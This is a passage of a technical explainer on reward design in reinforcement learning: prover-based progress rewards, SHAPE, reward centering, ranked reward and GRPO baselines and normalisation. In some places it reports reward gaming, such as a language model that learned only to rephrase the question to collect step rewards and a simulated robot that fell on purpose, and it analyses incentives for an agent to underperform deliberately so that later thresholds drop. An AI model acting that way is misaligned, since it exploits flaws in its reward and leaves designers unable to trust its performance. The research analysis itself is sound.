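A language model working on a mathematics problem usually gets a reward only at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The partial solution is the state, and the next line of reasoning is the action. A natural potential is the chance of reaching the correct answer from the current partial solution. If a step raises that chance from 30% to 50%, the model gets a reward of 0.2 for that step.

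Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rewarding Progress* that whether the bonus helps depends on whose chance of success it is based on. A bonus based on the model's own chance only makes the same update larger, because policy-gradient training already compares each step with the model's average chance of success at that point. They therefore measured progress by how often a different model, the *prover*, succeeds when it continues from the same partial solution.

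A very strong or very weak prover is a poor choice because it succeeds or fails from almost anywhere, so its chance of success barely changes from one step to the next. In a toy task of producing a hidden sequence of symbols, only provers of intermediate strength helped, and one of them made training about ten times as sample-efficient. In training on mathematics problems, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, was the best prover both for itself and for a model with 9 billion.

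It also matters that the bonus rewards the change in the chance of success, not its level. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the level under a strong prover, the model learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. The prover could still solve a rephrased question, so each repetition earned a high reward, just as riding in circles did in the bicycle example.

The policy invariance theorem doesn't fully cover the method. If training credited each step with all the later rises too, the rises would add up to the final result minus the prover's chance of success before the step, and the update would again be the same as with the outcome alone. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own rise. This is why the prover can affect learning, but a step can also earn a bonus for helping the prover without helping the model. Their analysis therefore requires a prover that distinguishes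 clearly between the model's steps and whose rises do not differ too much from the model's own.

For both models, accuracy on a standard set of competition problems was more than 7% higher with progress rewards than with outcome rewards, and training needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Earlier attempts at automatic step rewards had improved on outcome-only training by only 1–2%.

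Later methods define the potential in other ways. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) uses the logarithm of the estimated chance that the reasoning is still correct. Each step's reward is then the logarithm of the estimated chance that the step is correct, given that the earlier ones were. These rewards are never positive, so a model can't gain by padding its solution with extra steps. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses the score from a model that rates reasoning quality. The step bonuses add up to the score of the complete response. The theorem requires the potential to return to zero at the end, but this score does not, so the bonuses can change which response earns the most.

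*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately changes the goal to get shorter solutions. It splits each solution into segments and, at each boundary, makes the model answer immediately, several times, using at most 16 tokens (short pieces of text). The share of correct answers is the potential. In effect, the prover is the same model without time to think, which avoids the problem of measuring the model's own chance of success. Each segment's score is the final result plus 0.3 times the shaping bonus, with a discount factor that falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer.

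A very short segment that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 gets a shaping bonus of nearly 0.1. A long segment that does the same gets 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04, and one that raises the chance from 0.90 to 0.95 gets −0.045. Long reasoning therefore loses the most reward when the model could already answer. This dependence on length breaks policy invariance, but Ai and colleagues prove that a correct solution, however long, always earns more in total than a wrong one.

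They compared SHAPE with GRPO, a standard method that here based rewards only on the final result, and with MRT, a step-reward method from 2025. The table gives average accuracy and solution length on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Outcome only (GRPO) | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
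| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE gained about 3 percentage points over outcome-only training and shortened solutions by 23–32%. Discounting lowered the success rate of Ma and colleagues' models, but SHAPE discounts only the shaping bonus and keeps the full reward for a correct answer.

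MRT's bonus for a segment is the final result minus the chance of success at the segment's start. Ai and colleagues argue that this rewards a model for recovering from setbacks it caused. Suppose a model's chance goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and then to 1. The bonuses are 0.8 and 0.2, which total 1.0. If the model instead falls back from 0.8 to 0.2 and recovers to 0.8 before finishing, the total is 2.0. If the bonus were the undiscounted difference in potential, here the change in the chance of success, both routes would earn 0.8. The model gains from such setbacks only if the bonuses accumulate as reward. If each bonus affects only the update for its own segment, the chance at the start is an ordinary baseline, which the segment can't change.

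All these methods depend on estimates of the chance of success. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that estimates from sampled completions take a lot of compute and can be too low. If the estimate after one step is too low by 0.2, the reward for that step is 0.2 too low and the reward for the next is 0.2 too high. The total is still right, but some of the credit goes to the wrong step.

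## Comparing the agent with its own past results

The agent's past results are easier to obtain as a reference point than an estimate of the chance of success from every state. If the agent judges each reward against the average of its earlier rewards, that average serves as its aspiration level, and the designer doesn't have to search for one.

The idea goes back at least to Schwartz's R-learning algorithm, which subtracts the learned policy's average reward from every reward it learns from (*A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, 2026). R-learning aims for the highest average reward per step, without discounting future rewards. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same subtraction to ordinary discounted learning.

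### What centering removes

The simplest version keeps a running average r̄ and updates it after every reward:

r̄ ← r̄ + β(r − r̄)

Here β is the averaging rate, a small fraction, and the agent learns from r − r̄. In a task that never ends, the value of a state has two parts:

V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + relative value of s

The first part is the value of earning the average reward forever. The second part is how much better or worse than average the agent does when it starts from state s. Only the second part matters for choosing actions, because the first is the same for every state.

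In Naik and colleagues' example, the agent moves through three states in a fixed cycle, from A to B to C and back to A. Leaving A gives a reward of 3 and the other moves give 0, so the average reward is 1 per move.

| Discount factor | Ordinary values of A, B and C | Centered values of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
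| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the values of A and B are both about 100 and differ by about 2, so an error of 2% in either estimate can hide the difference. An agent whose estimates start at zero also has to raise each of them to about 100 separately. With centering, it learns the part they share as a single number.

Naik and colleagues tested this on a queue of jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, which the agent could accept or reject depending on how many servers were free. Each of the 50 runs lasted 80,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning did worse as the discount factor approached 1, while centered Q-learning did not, even at exactly 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, typical learned values were 268 without centering and 0.42 with it. A value of 268 corresponds to an average reward of about 2.7 per step, which would give values of about 2,700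 at a discount factor of 0.999. The uncentered agent had reached only 1,434 at that setting, so its estimates were probably still rising when the run ended.

Centering also protected the agents from shifts in the reward. When the researchers added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward in the queue task, the learning speed of ordinary Q-learning varied widely, as expected from the equivalence between fixed targets and starting values. The centered version performed about the same in all five cases. The results were similar when agents had to move a puck to changing positions, hold a pendulum upright or catch falling fruit.

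Centering also lets the designer raise the discount factor during training. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the ordinary value of A from 11.07 to 101.01, but the centered value only from 1.07 to 1.01, so a centered agent has little to relearn.

Like a fixed target, centering can change the goal in tasks where episodes end. In a maze that gives −1 per step until the agent reaches the exit, the average reward is −1. Every centered reward is then 0, so a faster route earns no more than a slower one.

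### The average of which policy?

Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy it knows, while the agent sometimes acts at random. A plain running average of rewards includes the results of those random actions, so it may differ from what the best policy would earn. An error of k in the average shifts every value by k/(1 − γ), which is the kind of offset that centering should remove.

Naik and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a row of seven states. The agent earned 7 for leaving at the right end and 1 for leaving at the left, and then returned to the middle. They wanted to estimate the values of a policy that goes left or right with equal probability, which earns 0.25 per step. The data came from an agent that went right 70% of the time and earned about 0.5 per step. As the running average rose from 0 towards 0.5, it passed 0.25, the correct figure for the policy being evaluated.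 The errors in the value estimates shrank until that point and then grew sharply.

Their remedy is to update the average with the same prediction error as the table, δ = r − r̄ + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), instead of with the reward alone:

r̄ ← r̄ + ηαδ

The constant η sets how fast the average r̄ moves. If the average and the table both start at zero, r̄ always equals η times the sum of the table's entries, because the same errors drive both updates. If the entries share a large positive offset, their sum is large, and r̄ rises until most of the offset is gone. If the best policy uses all N state-action pairs equally often, r̄ settles at a fraction ηN/(1 − γ + ηN) of the true average. For a table with 245 entries, as in the small grid worlds, with η = 1/16 and γ = 0.99, this fraction is 99.9%.

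When a neural network makes the estimates, the estimate for a state doesn't change by exactly the learning rate α times the prediction error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) compared the prediction error with the change in the estimate divided by α. In the Atari game Breakout, the gap between the two was wider for a network with 6.7 million parameters than for one with 0.4 million. They report that the choice between the two quantities can affect how well deep average-reward methods perform.

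### Centering in larger tasks

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) added centering based on prediction errors to several standard deep learning methods. They tested these on 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games, all modified so that the stream of rewards never ended, and ran each setting ten times. The table gives the change in average reward during training for four methods on some of the robot tasks. The researchers measured how far each agent's reward exceeded that of a random policy, so a gain of 100% means that this lead doubled.

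| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, no resets | +377% | +85% | +2,273% | +26% |
| Reacher, no resets | 0% | 0% | 0% | +1% |
| Pusher, no resets | +10% | 0% | 0% | +3% |
| Hopper, reset after a fall | +3% | +11% | +8% | +4% |
| Humanoid, reset after a fall | +103% | +110% | +58% | +13% |

The average gain for SAC over all 15 robot tasks was 158%, but only about 7% without Swimmer. Swimmer's gain was 2,273%, mainly because the uncentered agent had barely improved on acting at random in that task.

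The gains on Humanoid are easier to interpret. A random policy earns about 4.6 per step and trained agents earned between 6 and 8, so most of the reward is an offset common to both, which centering removes. Results hardly changed on Reacher and Pusher, where a robot arm reaches for a target position or pushes an object to it.

Some of the smaller gains may be due to luck. Wan and colleagues reported the best setting for each method, and they tried 15 combinations of discount factor and averaging rate for the centered agents but only two discount factors for the others.

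The evidence on shifted rewards is much stronger. In the five tasks that reset after a fall or flip, adding 100 to every reward lowered the uncentered agents' final results by 21% to 137%. A loss above 100% means the agent did worse than random. The centered agents' results changed by less than 8% in either direction.

Centering helped less reliably with long horizons. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 cut the Humanoid agents' results by 42–75% without centering and by 3–13% with it. But when an ant-like robot had to learn without resets, SAC's results fell by about 41% with or without centering. None of the methods had learned that task well even at 0.99, and centering doesn't help an agent that fails to explore.

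A plain running average also worked better than expected. When the ant-like robot had resets, it improved TD3 by 40%, compared with 33% for the error-based version. But the error-based version did best overall, and the plain average made DDPG 28% worse on Swimmer.

Turning an episodic task into one that never ends can change what the designer is asking for. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, trained SAC with a running average on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The reward was 1 per step except when the robot fell, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large movements. Most runs reached a higher average reward than ordinary SAC, but they did so because the robot repeatedly dived forward and fell. It earned less than 1,000 between resets, about as much as it would have earned by standing still.

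In the original task, a fall ends the episode, so the agent earns no further reward. In the continuing version, the agent loses one point for a fall and the simulator stands the robot back up. Centering requires a task without endings, though it didn't create this incentive. Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant reward and set the penalty for a fall at 500 points. The agent then matched ordinary SAC on the original score and was less sensitive to the choice of discount factor.

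Wan and colleagues found a similar effect in agents without centering. When SAC learned Humanoid as a continuing task with a penalty of 10 per fall, it earned a reward of 8.0 per step and fell about 160 times in 10,000 steps. When it learned the episodic version, it earned 6.2 per step and fell about once. In a separate comparison, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut falls from 215 to 2 and barely changed the reward, not counting penalties.

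### Could an average replace the search for a target?

If the best target were the average reward, Dubey and colleagues could have let the agent measure it instead of searching for it themselves. The table compares the best target with the average reward for agents with a fixed target and no expectation term.

| Task | Best target | Reward earned per step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed food, agent can stay | 0.9 | 0.84 |
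| Fixed food, agent sent away | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Moving food | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Large grid | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Bandit with well-separated arms | 3.5 | 0.93 |

The first two pairs are close, although an effective target of 0.45 worked just as well in the first world. With moving food, the average includes the time the agent spent searching after each move, and the best target is nearer to the agent's average reward while on the food. In the large grid, the best target was an eighth of the average. In the bandit task, it was far above the reward from even the best arm.

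A bigger obstacle is that much of a target's benefit comes before the agent first finds food, when a running average is still zero. Until then, the agent would wander at random, just like one trained on the objective reward. Poison would make matters worse, because its reward of −1 would pull the average below zero and every empty square would then give a small positive reward.

A running average is also less useful than a fixed target after the food moves, because the average falls while the agent waits on the empty square. The deduction that should drive the agent away therefore shrinks too. At an averaging rate of 0.01, it halves in 69 steps.

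A designer could start the average at a positive number and let the agent's results gradually replace it. Until the agent finds food, any positive target makes untried actions look better than tried ones, so this number would need little tuning. But it would have to fade slowly. At the rate of 0.0003 that Farrahi and Mahmood used, an average that starts at 0.9 is still about 0.85 after 200 steps, roughly when the comparison agent settled on the food. Nearly half of the starting number would remain after 2,500 steps, the agent's whole life in the first world, so the agent would mostly be using the designer's target. The average can take over as the target once the agent has finished searching and is earning steadily, as in most of the tasks where centering did well.

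### Rewarding the agent for beating its recent scores

*Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) used past results more aggressively. Its agent had to pack items into the smallest possible box. The agent's final score was the surface area of an ideal cube divided by that of the box it needed, so a perfect packing scored 1. Like the board-game program AlphaZero, the agent learned by searching through possible moves with the help of a neural network and training the network on the results.

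AlphaZero plays against itself, so it always faces an opponent of its own strength. Packing has no opponent, so Laterre and colleagues compared each new score with the agent's last 250. They set a threshold at, for example, the 75th percentile of those scores. The agent gets +1 for a score above the threshold and −1 for a score below it. A perfect score always gets +1, and any other score equal to the threshold gets +1 or −1 at random. If every tie gave +1, the agent could collect the full reward by staying at its current level.

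Ranking can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in reward. In the two-dimensional version, the best score was 1 and the next best was 0.96, so a threshold between them turns a difference of 0.04 into a difference of 2. This reward is the step function from Rayo and Becker's model, with a reference point that rises as the agent improves.

During training on ten-item problems, the method did better with ranking than without it at all three thresholds tested (50%, 75% and 90%), and did best at 75%. The table shows the trained networks' scores without the search.

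| Problem | No ranking | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D, 10 items | 0.807 | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.871 |
| 3D, 50 items | 0.762 | 0.838 | 0.816 | 0.817 |
| 2D, 10 items | 0.938 | 0.953 | 0.926 | 0.950 |
| 2D, 50 items | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.958 |

Ranking clearly helped in three dimensions. It made little difference in two dimensions, where scores were already high, and the 75% threshold did worse there than no ranking at every problem size. Laterre and colleagues suggest that a high threshold is like an opponent that is too strong, because the agent seldom wins even when it plays much better than its own average.

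Ranking can also change the goal, because the agent maximises its chance of beating the threshold instead of its average score. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, and the agent can choose between a guaranteed score of 0.88 and a gamble that gives 0.95 a third of the time and 0.60 otherwise. The gamble averages about 0.72, but its expected ranked reward is −1/3, compared with −1 for the safe choice. Packing a given set of items involves no chance, so the highest-scoring packing always earns a ranked reward at least as high as any other.

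Differences in difficulty between problems cause another kind of error. An excellent packing of an awkward set of items may score below the threshold, and the agent then learns to avoid what it did well. Laterre and colleagues had the agent attempt each problem several times so that its scores would be comparable. This did not improve results, which they attribute to their problems being about equally hard.

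The review *Beyond Games* (2023) calls this family of methods self-competition. An agent can learn from a single past score whether it did better, but very little about how to improve. Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues therefore let the agent plan against the moves its past policy might make (*Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, 2023). With half the search budget, this method beat all the single-player versions they compared it with.

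When a real opponent is available, an older version of the agent may not be the best choice. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that, in a card game, agents trained against their current selves did better in all three tests than agents trained against saved earlier versions. The difference was 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points with PPO and 3.7 to 6.1 points with a second method. Earlier versions add variety, but they put less pressure on the agent to keep improving.

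*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses a model's past performance to choose its training material. One model generates programs for another to learn from. The generator's reward estimates the difference between the learner's loss on a program with its current weights and its loss with the weights it had halfway through training so far. On most datasets, this reward was the best or nearly the best of the variants tested. Shuffling the rewards among the programs in a batch made the results much worse, and reversing their sign left the learner worse than an untrained model.

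### Does it pay to hold back?

Like the creature in Rayo and Becker's model, an agent judged against its own past might gain by doing worse now. Whether it gains depends on how far ahead it looks and when its task ends.

Suppose the training reward is r − r̄, where r̄ is the running average of earlier rewards, and the agent takes into account how its actions will change that average. One extra unit of reward adds 1 now. It also raises the average by β at the next step, by β(1 − β) at the one after, and so on, and each rise is a later deduction. Over an endless future with discount factor γ, the deductions add up to βγ/(1 − γ(1 − β)). What remains of the extra unit is

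1 − βγ/(1 − γ(1 − β)) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − β))

With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 0.092. It is the same at every step, so a policy's total training reward is 0.092 times its total objective reward, minus a constant that depends on the starting average. Because the factor is positive, the best policy stays the best, but the differences between policies shrink to about an eleventh of their size. As γ approaches 1, these differences disappear. An agent that earns 5 per step forever and one that earns 1 per step forever both end up with a training reward of zero.

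Now suppose the task lasts for a fixed number of steps and the agent doesn't discount. A reward of 1 with n steps left causes deductions of β + β(1 − β) + … + β(1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹, which add up to 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ, so the reward counts as only (1 − β)ⁿ. For β = 0.1 and n = 20, that is 0.12, while a reward on the last step counts in full. The agent would therefore prefer a reward of 1 on the last step to a reward of 8 with 20 steps left.

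All these weights are positive, so the agent never gains by throwing reward away, but it does gain by postponing reward if the task allows it. Ordinary discounting doesn't remove this incentive over a fixed span. With a discount factor of 0.99, the early reward has a weight of 0.18 and the last one has a weight of 0.82.

Economists call a similar problem the ratchet effect. If a planner raises a factory's quota after every good year, its managers have a reason to keep output down. They may do so even if there is no final year, because extra output takes effort, and nobody subtracts last year's effort from this year's. The same can happen to an artificial agent if the comparison leaves out part of its reward. Suppose an action earns 1 point and uses energy worth 0.2. If the designer subtracts only the average of the points, the endless-future calculation makes the action worth 0.092 − 0.2,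 which is negative, so the agent does nothing. If the designer first combines points and energy into one reward and then subtracts its average, the points and the energy penalty shrink by the same factor, and the action remains worthwhile.

Centered Q-learning largely avoids the problem because it treats r̄ as fixed when it compares actions. A fast-moving average could still cause trouble, since lower training rewards would follow each success and the agent might attribute them to the states it reaches next. A slow average spreads the deductions over many steps, so each one is small. At a rate of 0.0003, a reward with 20 steps left keeps 99% of its worth, and one with 1,000 steps left keeps 74%.

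In ranked reward, an agent could lower the threshold for later games by deliberately packing poorly in a series of games. Laterre and colleagues' agent has no incentive to do this, because each move gets credit only for the result of its own game. An agent trained to maximise its ranked reward over many games would have that incentive.

A success can lower later rewards even when the reward doesn't depend on an average. Farrahi and Mahmood had to redesign a task in which a robot arm reaches for a goal that moves after each successful reach. The usual reward is minus the distance to the goal, so each success would increase the distance and lower the reward. The arm could earn more by staying close to one goal without reaching it. They replaced this reward with 100 points for each successful reach.

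## Comparing several answers to the same question

An agent's past scores are a poor standard when some tasks are harder than others. A language model can avoid this problem by answering the same question several times, so that the task is equally hard for every answer being compared.

The model writes a group of answers, and an automatic checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The group's average reward is the baseline, so training makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. PPO, the older standard method, takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. That network is typically as large as the model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so replacing it with a group average saves a lot of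 computing.

### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a question, and r(y) the reward for that answer. The expected reward is Σ π(y) r(y), and the direction that raises it fastest is its gradient:

Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

The two sides are equal because ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y). The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling answers and averaging r(y) ∇log π(y). Subtracting a baseline b from every reward doesn't change the right-hand side, because it adds −b times the gradient of the total probability, and that gradient is zero since the total probability is always 1. The baseline can depend on the question or on earlier answers, but not on the answer whose reward it adjusts.

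The noise does depend on the baseline. Suppose a model has a single parameter, the log-odds of answering a question correctly, and its chance of success p is 0.25. Then ∇log π is 1 − p = 0.75 for a right answer and −p = −0.25 for a wrong one. The table shows the update from a single answer.

| Baseline | Update after a right answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
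| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

Subtracting the average reward, 0.25, removes a third of the noise. The baseline that leaves the least noise is an average that gives more weight to answers with a large gradient, here 0.75. On an easy question with p = 0.75, subtracting the average reward would double the noise, from 0.11 to 0.22.

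### Committing early or continuing to explore

Baselines of 0 and 1.5 give the same average update and the same noise, but they push the model in different directions after a right answer. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that such differences can determine what an agent learns.

In one experiment, an agent chose between three arms that always gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. At first, it had a less than 1% chance of choosing the best arm and about an 88% chance of choosing the worst. The researchers calculated the baseline with the least noise, then tried baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it, which are as noisy as each other. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the arm that gave 0.7, while all 15 with the higher one reached the best arm. Even the least noisy baseline sometimes led to the second-best arm, whereas using the average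 reward as the baseline led to the best one, though sometimes slowly.

A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so pulling an arm usually makes the agent more likely to pull it again, even if the arm is a poor one. Each repeat strengthens this preference. In a simpler task with rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of −1 left between 5% and 22% of 100 runs stuck on the arm that gave 0, and larger update steps made this more common. A high baseline makes the agent less likely to repeat its last action and more likely to try another. The proof that baselines do no harm on average doesn't rule out these effects, because each update changes what the agent samples next.

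These runs used the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes very large changes to the policy after unlikely actions. Chung and colleagues saw similar patterns with ordinary policy gradients, though they showed that ordinary gradients converge more reliably in the two-armed task. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise attributes the benefit of an average-reward baseline mainly to less aggressive updates rather than lower noise.

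A language model trained with a baseline of 0 learns only from right answers, and one trained with a baseline of 1 learns only from wrong ones. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) points out that the baseline controls how many answers count as good or bad, and so how much the model explores. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that tokens with positive advantages are the main reason models lose variety during training. Both findings fit the pattern in the three-armed task.

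The effect on accuracy is less clear. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group average with 0 or 1 while training on science questions. With either 8 or 1,024 training examples, both versions reached about the same single-answer accuracy as ordinary GRPO. In mathematics, however, Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that learning only from wrong answers worked better.

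### Eight answers, two of them right

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The group average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25.

This average breaks the rule in the proof, because each answer contributes to its own baseline. *Leave-one-out* avoids this by comparing each answer with the average of the other seven. A right answer then has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86, and a wrong one has −2/7 = −0.29. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show that leave-one-out advantages equal the group-average advantages multiplied by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of answers. With eight answers, the factor is 8/7 for every answer to every question. Using the group average therefore makes all updates slightly smaller without changing their direction, and a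 higher learning rate can offset the difference.

Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by the group's *spread*, the standard deviation of its rewards. With two right answers out of eight, the spread is 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones.

| Right answers out of 8 | Minus group average (right, wrong) | Leave-one-out (right, wrong) | Divided by spread (right, wrong) |
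|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88, −0.13 | 1.00, −0.14 | 2.65, −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.86, −0.29 | 1.73, −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.57, −0.57 | 1.00, −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.13, −0.88 | 0.14, −1.00 | 0.38, −2.65 |

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The spread is also zero, so trainers usually add a small number to it to avoid dividing by zero.

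If a model gets a question right with probability p, the chance that a group of eight answers is unanimous, either all right or all wrong, is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% for a question the model gets right half the time, but 66% for one it gets right 5% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that other researchers had given to Llama-3.1-8B 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would have produced unanimous answers, from which the model learns nothing. With groups of 64, 17% still would have.

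The share of unanimous groups can also grow during training, as the model masters more questions. In a GRPO run reported in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025), it rose from about 60% to over 80%. Unanimous groups waste computation, but they don't bias the group-average method, because the proof already includes them among the possible outcomes. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards them and samples replacements. This fills each batch with useful groups, but the model still has to generate the discarded answers.

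### Dividing by the spread changes the goal

Without the division, a question's average update points along ∇p, the direction that raises the chance of a right answer. Adding these updates over all questions raises the average success rate, which is the objective reward. In a large group, the spread is close to √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it turns the average update into

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ (2 arcsin √p)

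Davis and Recht (2025) explain in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, where p is the model's success rate on a question. A small improvement on a question that the model gets right 5% of the time counts 4.6 times as much as it would in the average success rate, compared with only twice as much at 50%. Very easy questions get the same extra weight as very hard ones.

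Suppose a model can raise its success rate either from 5% to 7% on one question or from 50% to 53% on another. The second change would raise the average success rate more, since it is a gain of 3 points rather than 2. But the first would increase GRPO's objective more, by 0.085 compared with 0.060.

If the model can learn to answer every question correctly, the two objectives don't conflict, because both are highest when every p is 1. The division then affects only how training reaches the best policy. The objectives conflict when improving on some questions makes the model worse on others. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformation over the plain success rate.

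Small groups weaken the effect because they are often unanimous on the hardest questions. In Bay and Yearick's calculations, a group of eight produces 54% of the large-group update at a success rate of 5%, and 93% at a success rate of 50%. The harder question therefore gets only about 1.3 times the weight of the easier one, compared with 2.3 times in a large group.

Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 questions. For the quarter that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. However, each simulated question had its own parameter, so improving on one never made performance on another worse. Part of the gap may also come from larger steps, because the spread of right-or-wrong rewards is never more than 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage.

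Tests on real language models have found little difference. *Magistral* (2025), a report from the French company Mistral, compared dividing by the question's spread, dividing by a spread calculated over many questions, and not dividing at all. The choice did not significantly affect test scores or how much answers lengthened during training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared the same three options and found dividing by a spread calculated over many questions marginally better. Using one spread for the whole batch rescales all its questions equally, so it keeps their relative weights.

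The division could matter more when a reward can take many values. If half the answers in a group score 0.50 and half score 0.51, their advantages after division are −1 and +1, the same as if half had been wrong and half right. If the difference of 0.01 is only a scoring error, the model learns from it as strongly as it would from a real difference in quality.

### Rewarding long wrong answers

GRPO as first published also averages each answer's update over its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 is then penalized by 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but by only 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. The same averaging makes it reinforce short right answers more strongly than long ones.

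Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in all five popular open-source PPO programs they examined, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives separate evidence from a simpler fine-tuning method, in which models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on right ones.

Hard questions take more work and also produce more mistakes, so wrong answers can be longer than right ones even without this bias. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, averaged about 8,200 characters while right ones averaged about 5,000.

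They tested the bias by removing both the division by length and the division by spread from GRPO. They called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right", and used each method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the rewards had almost stopped rising. With Dr. GRPO, the model's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was about the same. The division by length is the more likely cause of the longer answers, but they removed both divisions at once, so the experiment can't confirm it.

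Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters, which took 27 hours on eight processors. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 26.5% to 51.4%, and its score on one of them, the 2024 AIME competition, rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. Much of the average gain came from undoing the harm of a badly suited prompt. With no special prompt format, the model already averaged 38.2% before training, so training added about 13 points. Other models of the same size averaged 46–48%, but they were trained by reinforcement learning on different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the two removed terms mattered.

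### Which baseline works best?

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses three options for the baseline: none, the average reward of the other answers, and the model's true expected reward on the question. Nobody knows the true expected reward in practice, but the paper proves that the group average works just as well with enough samples.

The proof concerns many attempts at the same question, but in tasks such as balancing a pole or controlling a simulated robot, a group may contain episodes that began differently. A single score for a long episode also gives little information about which steps went well. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO-style baselines with PPO's learned value in such tasks. PPO did better in all except short ones such as pole balancing. Smaller groups also worked better than larger ones, which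 the researchers take as a sign that their groups mixed unrelated episodes. A learned value gives each step its own baseline, much as progress rewards do for the steps of a solution.

Xu and Ding's method, SPO, estimates the model's chance of success on each question with a running average, v, of its rewards on that question. The advantage is the reward r minus v before the update, so the baseline doesn't depend on the current answer. The averaging rate depends on how much the model has changed since it last answered the question. After a large change, the estimate covers roughly the last 8 answers, and after a small one up to 25. If the model has been getting a question right a quarter of the time and now gets it wrong, the advantage is −0.25, even with no other answers to compare. As in ranked reward, the model gains nothing by holding back, because each answer gets credit only for its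 own result.

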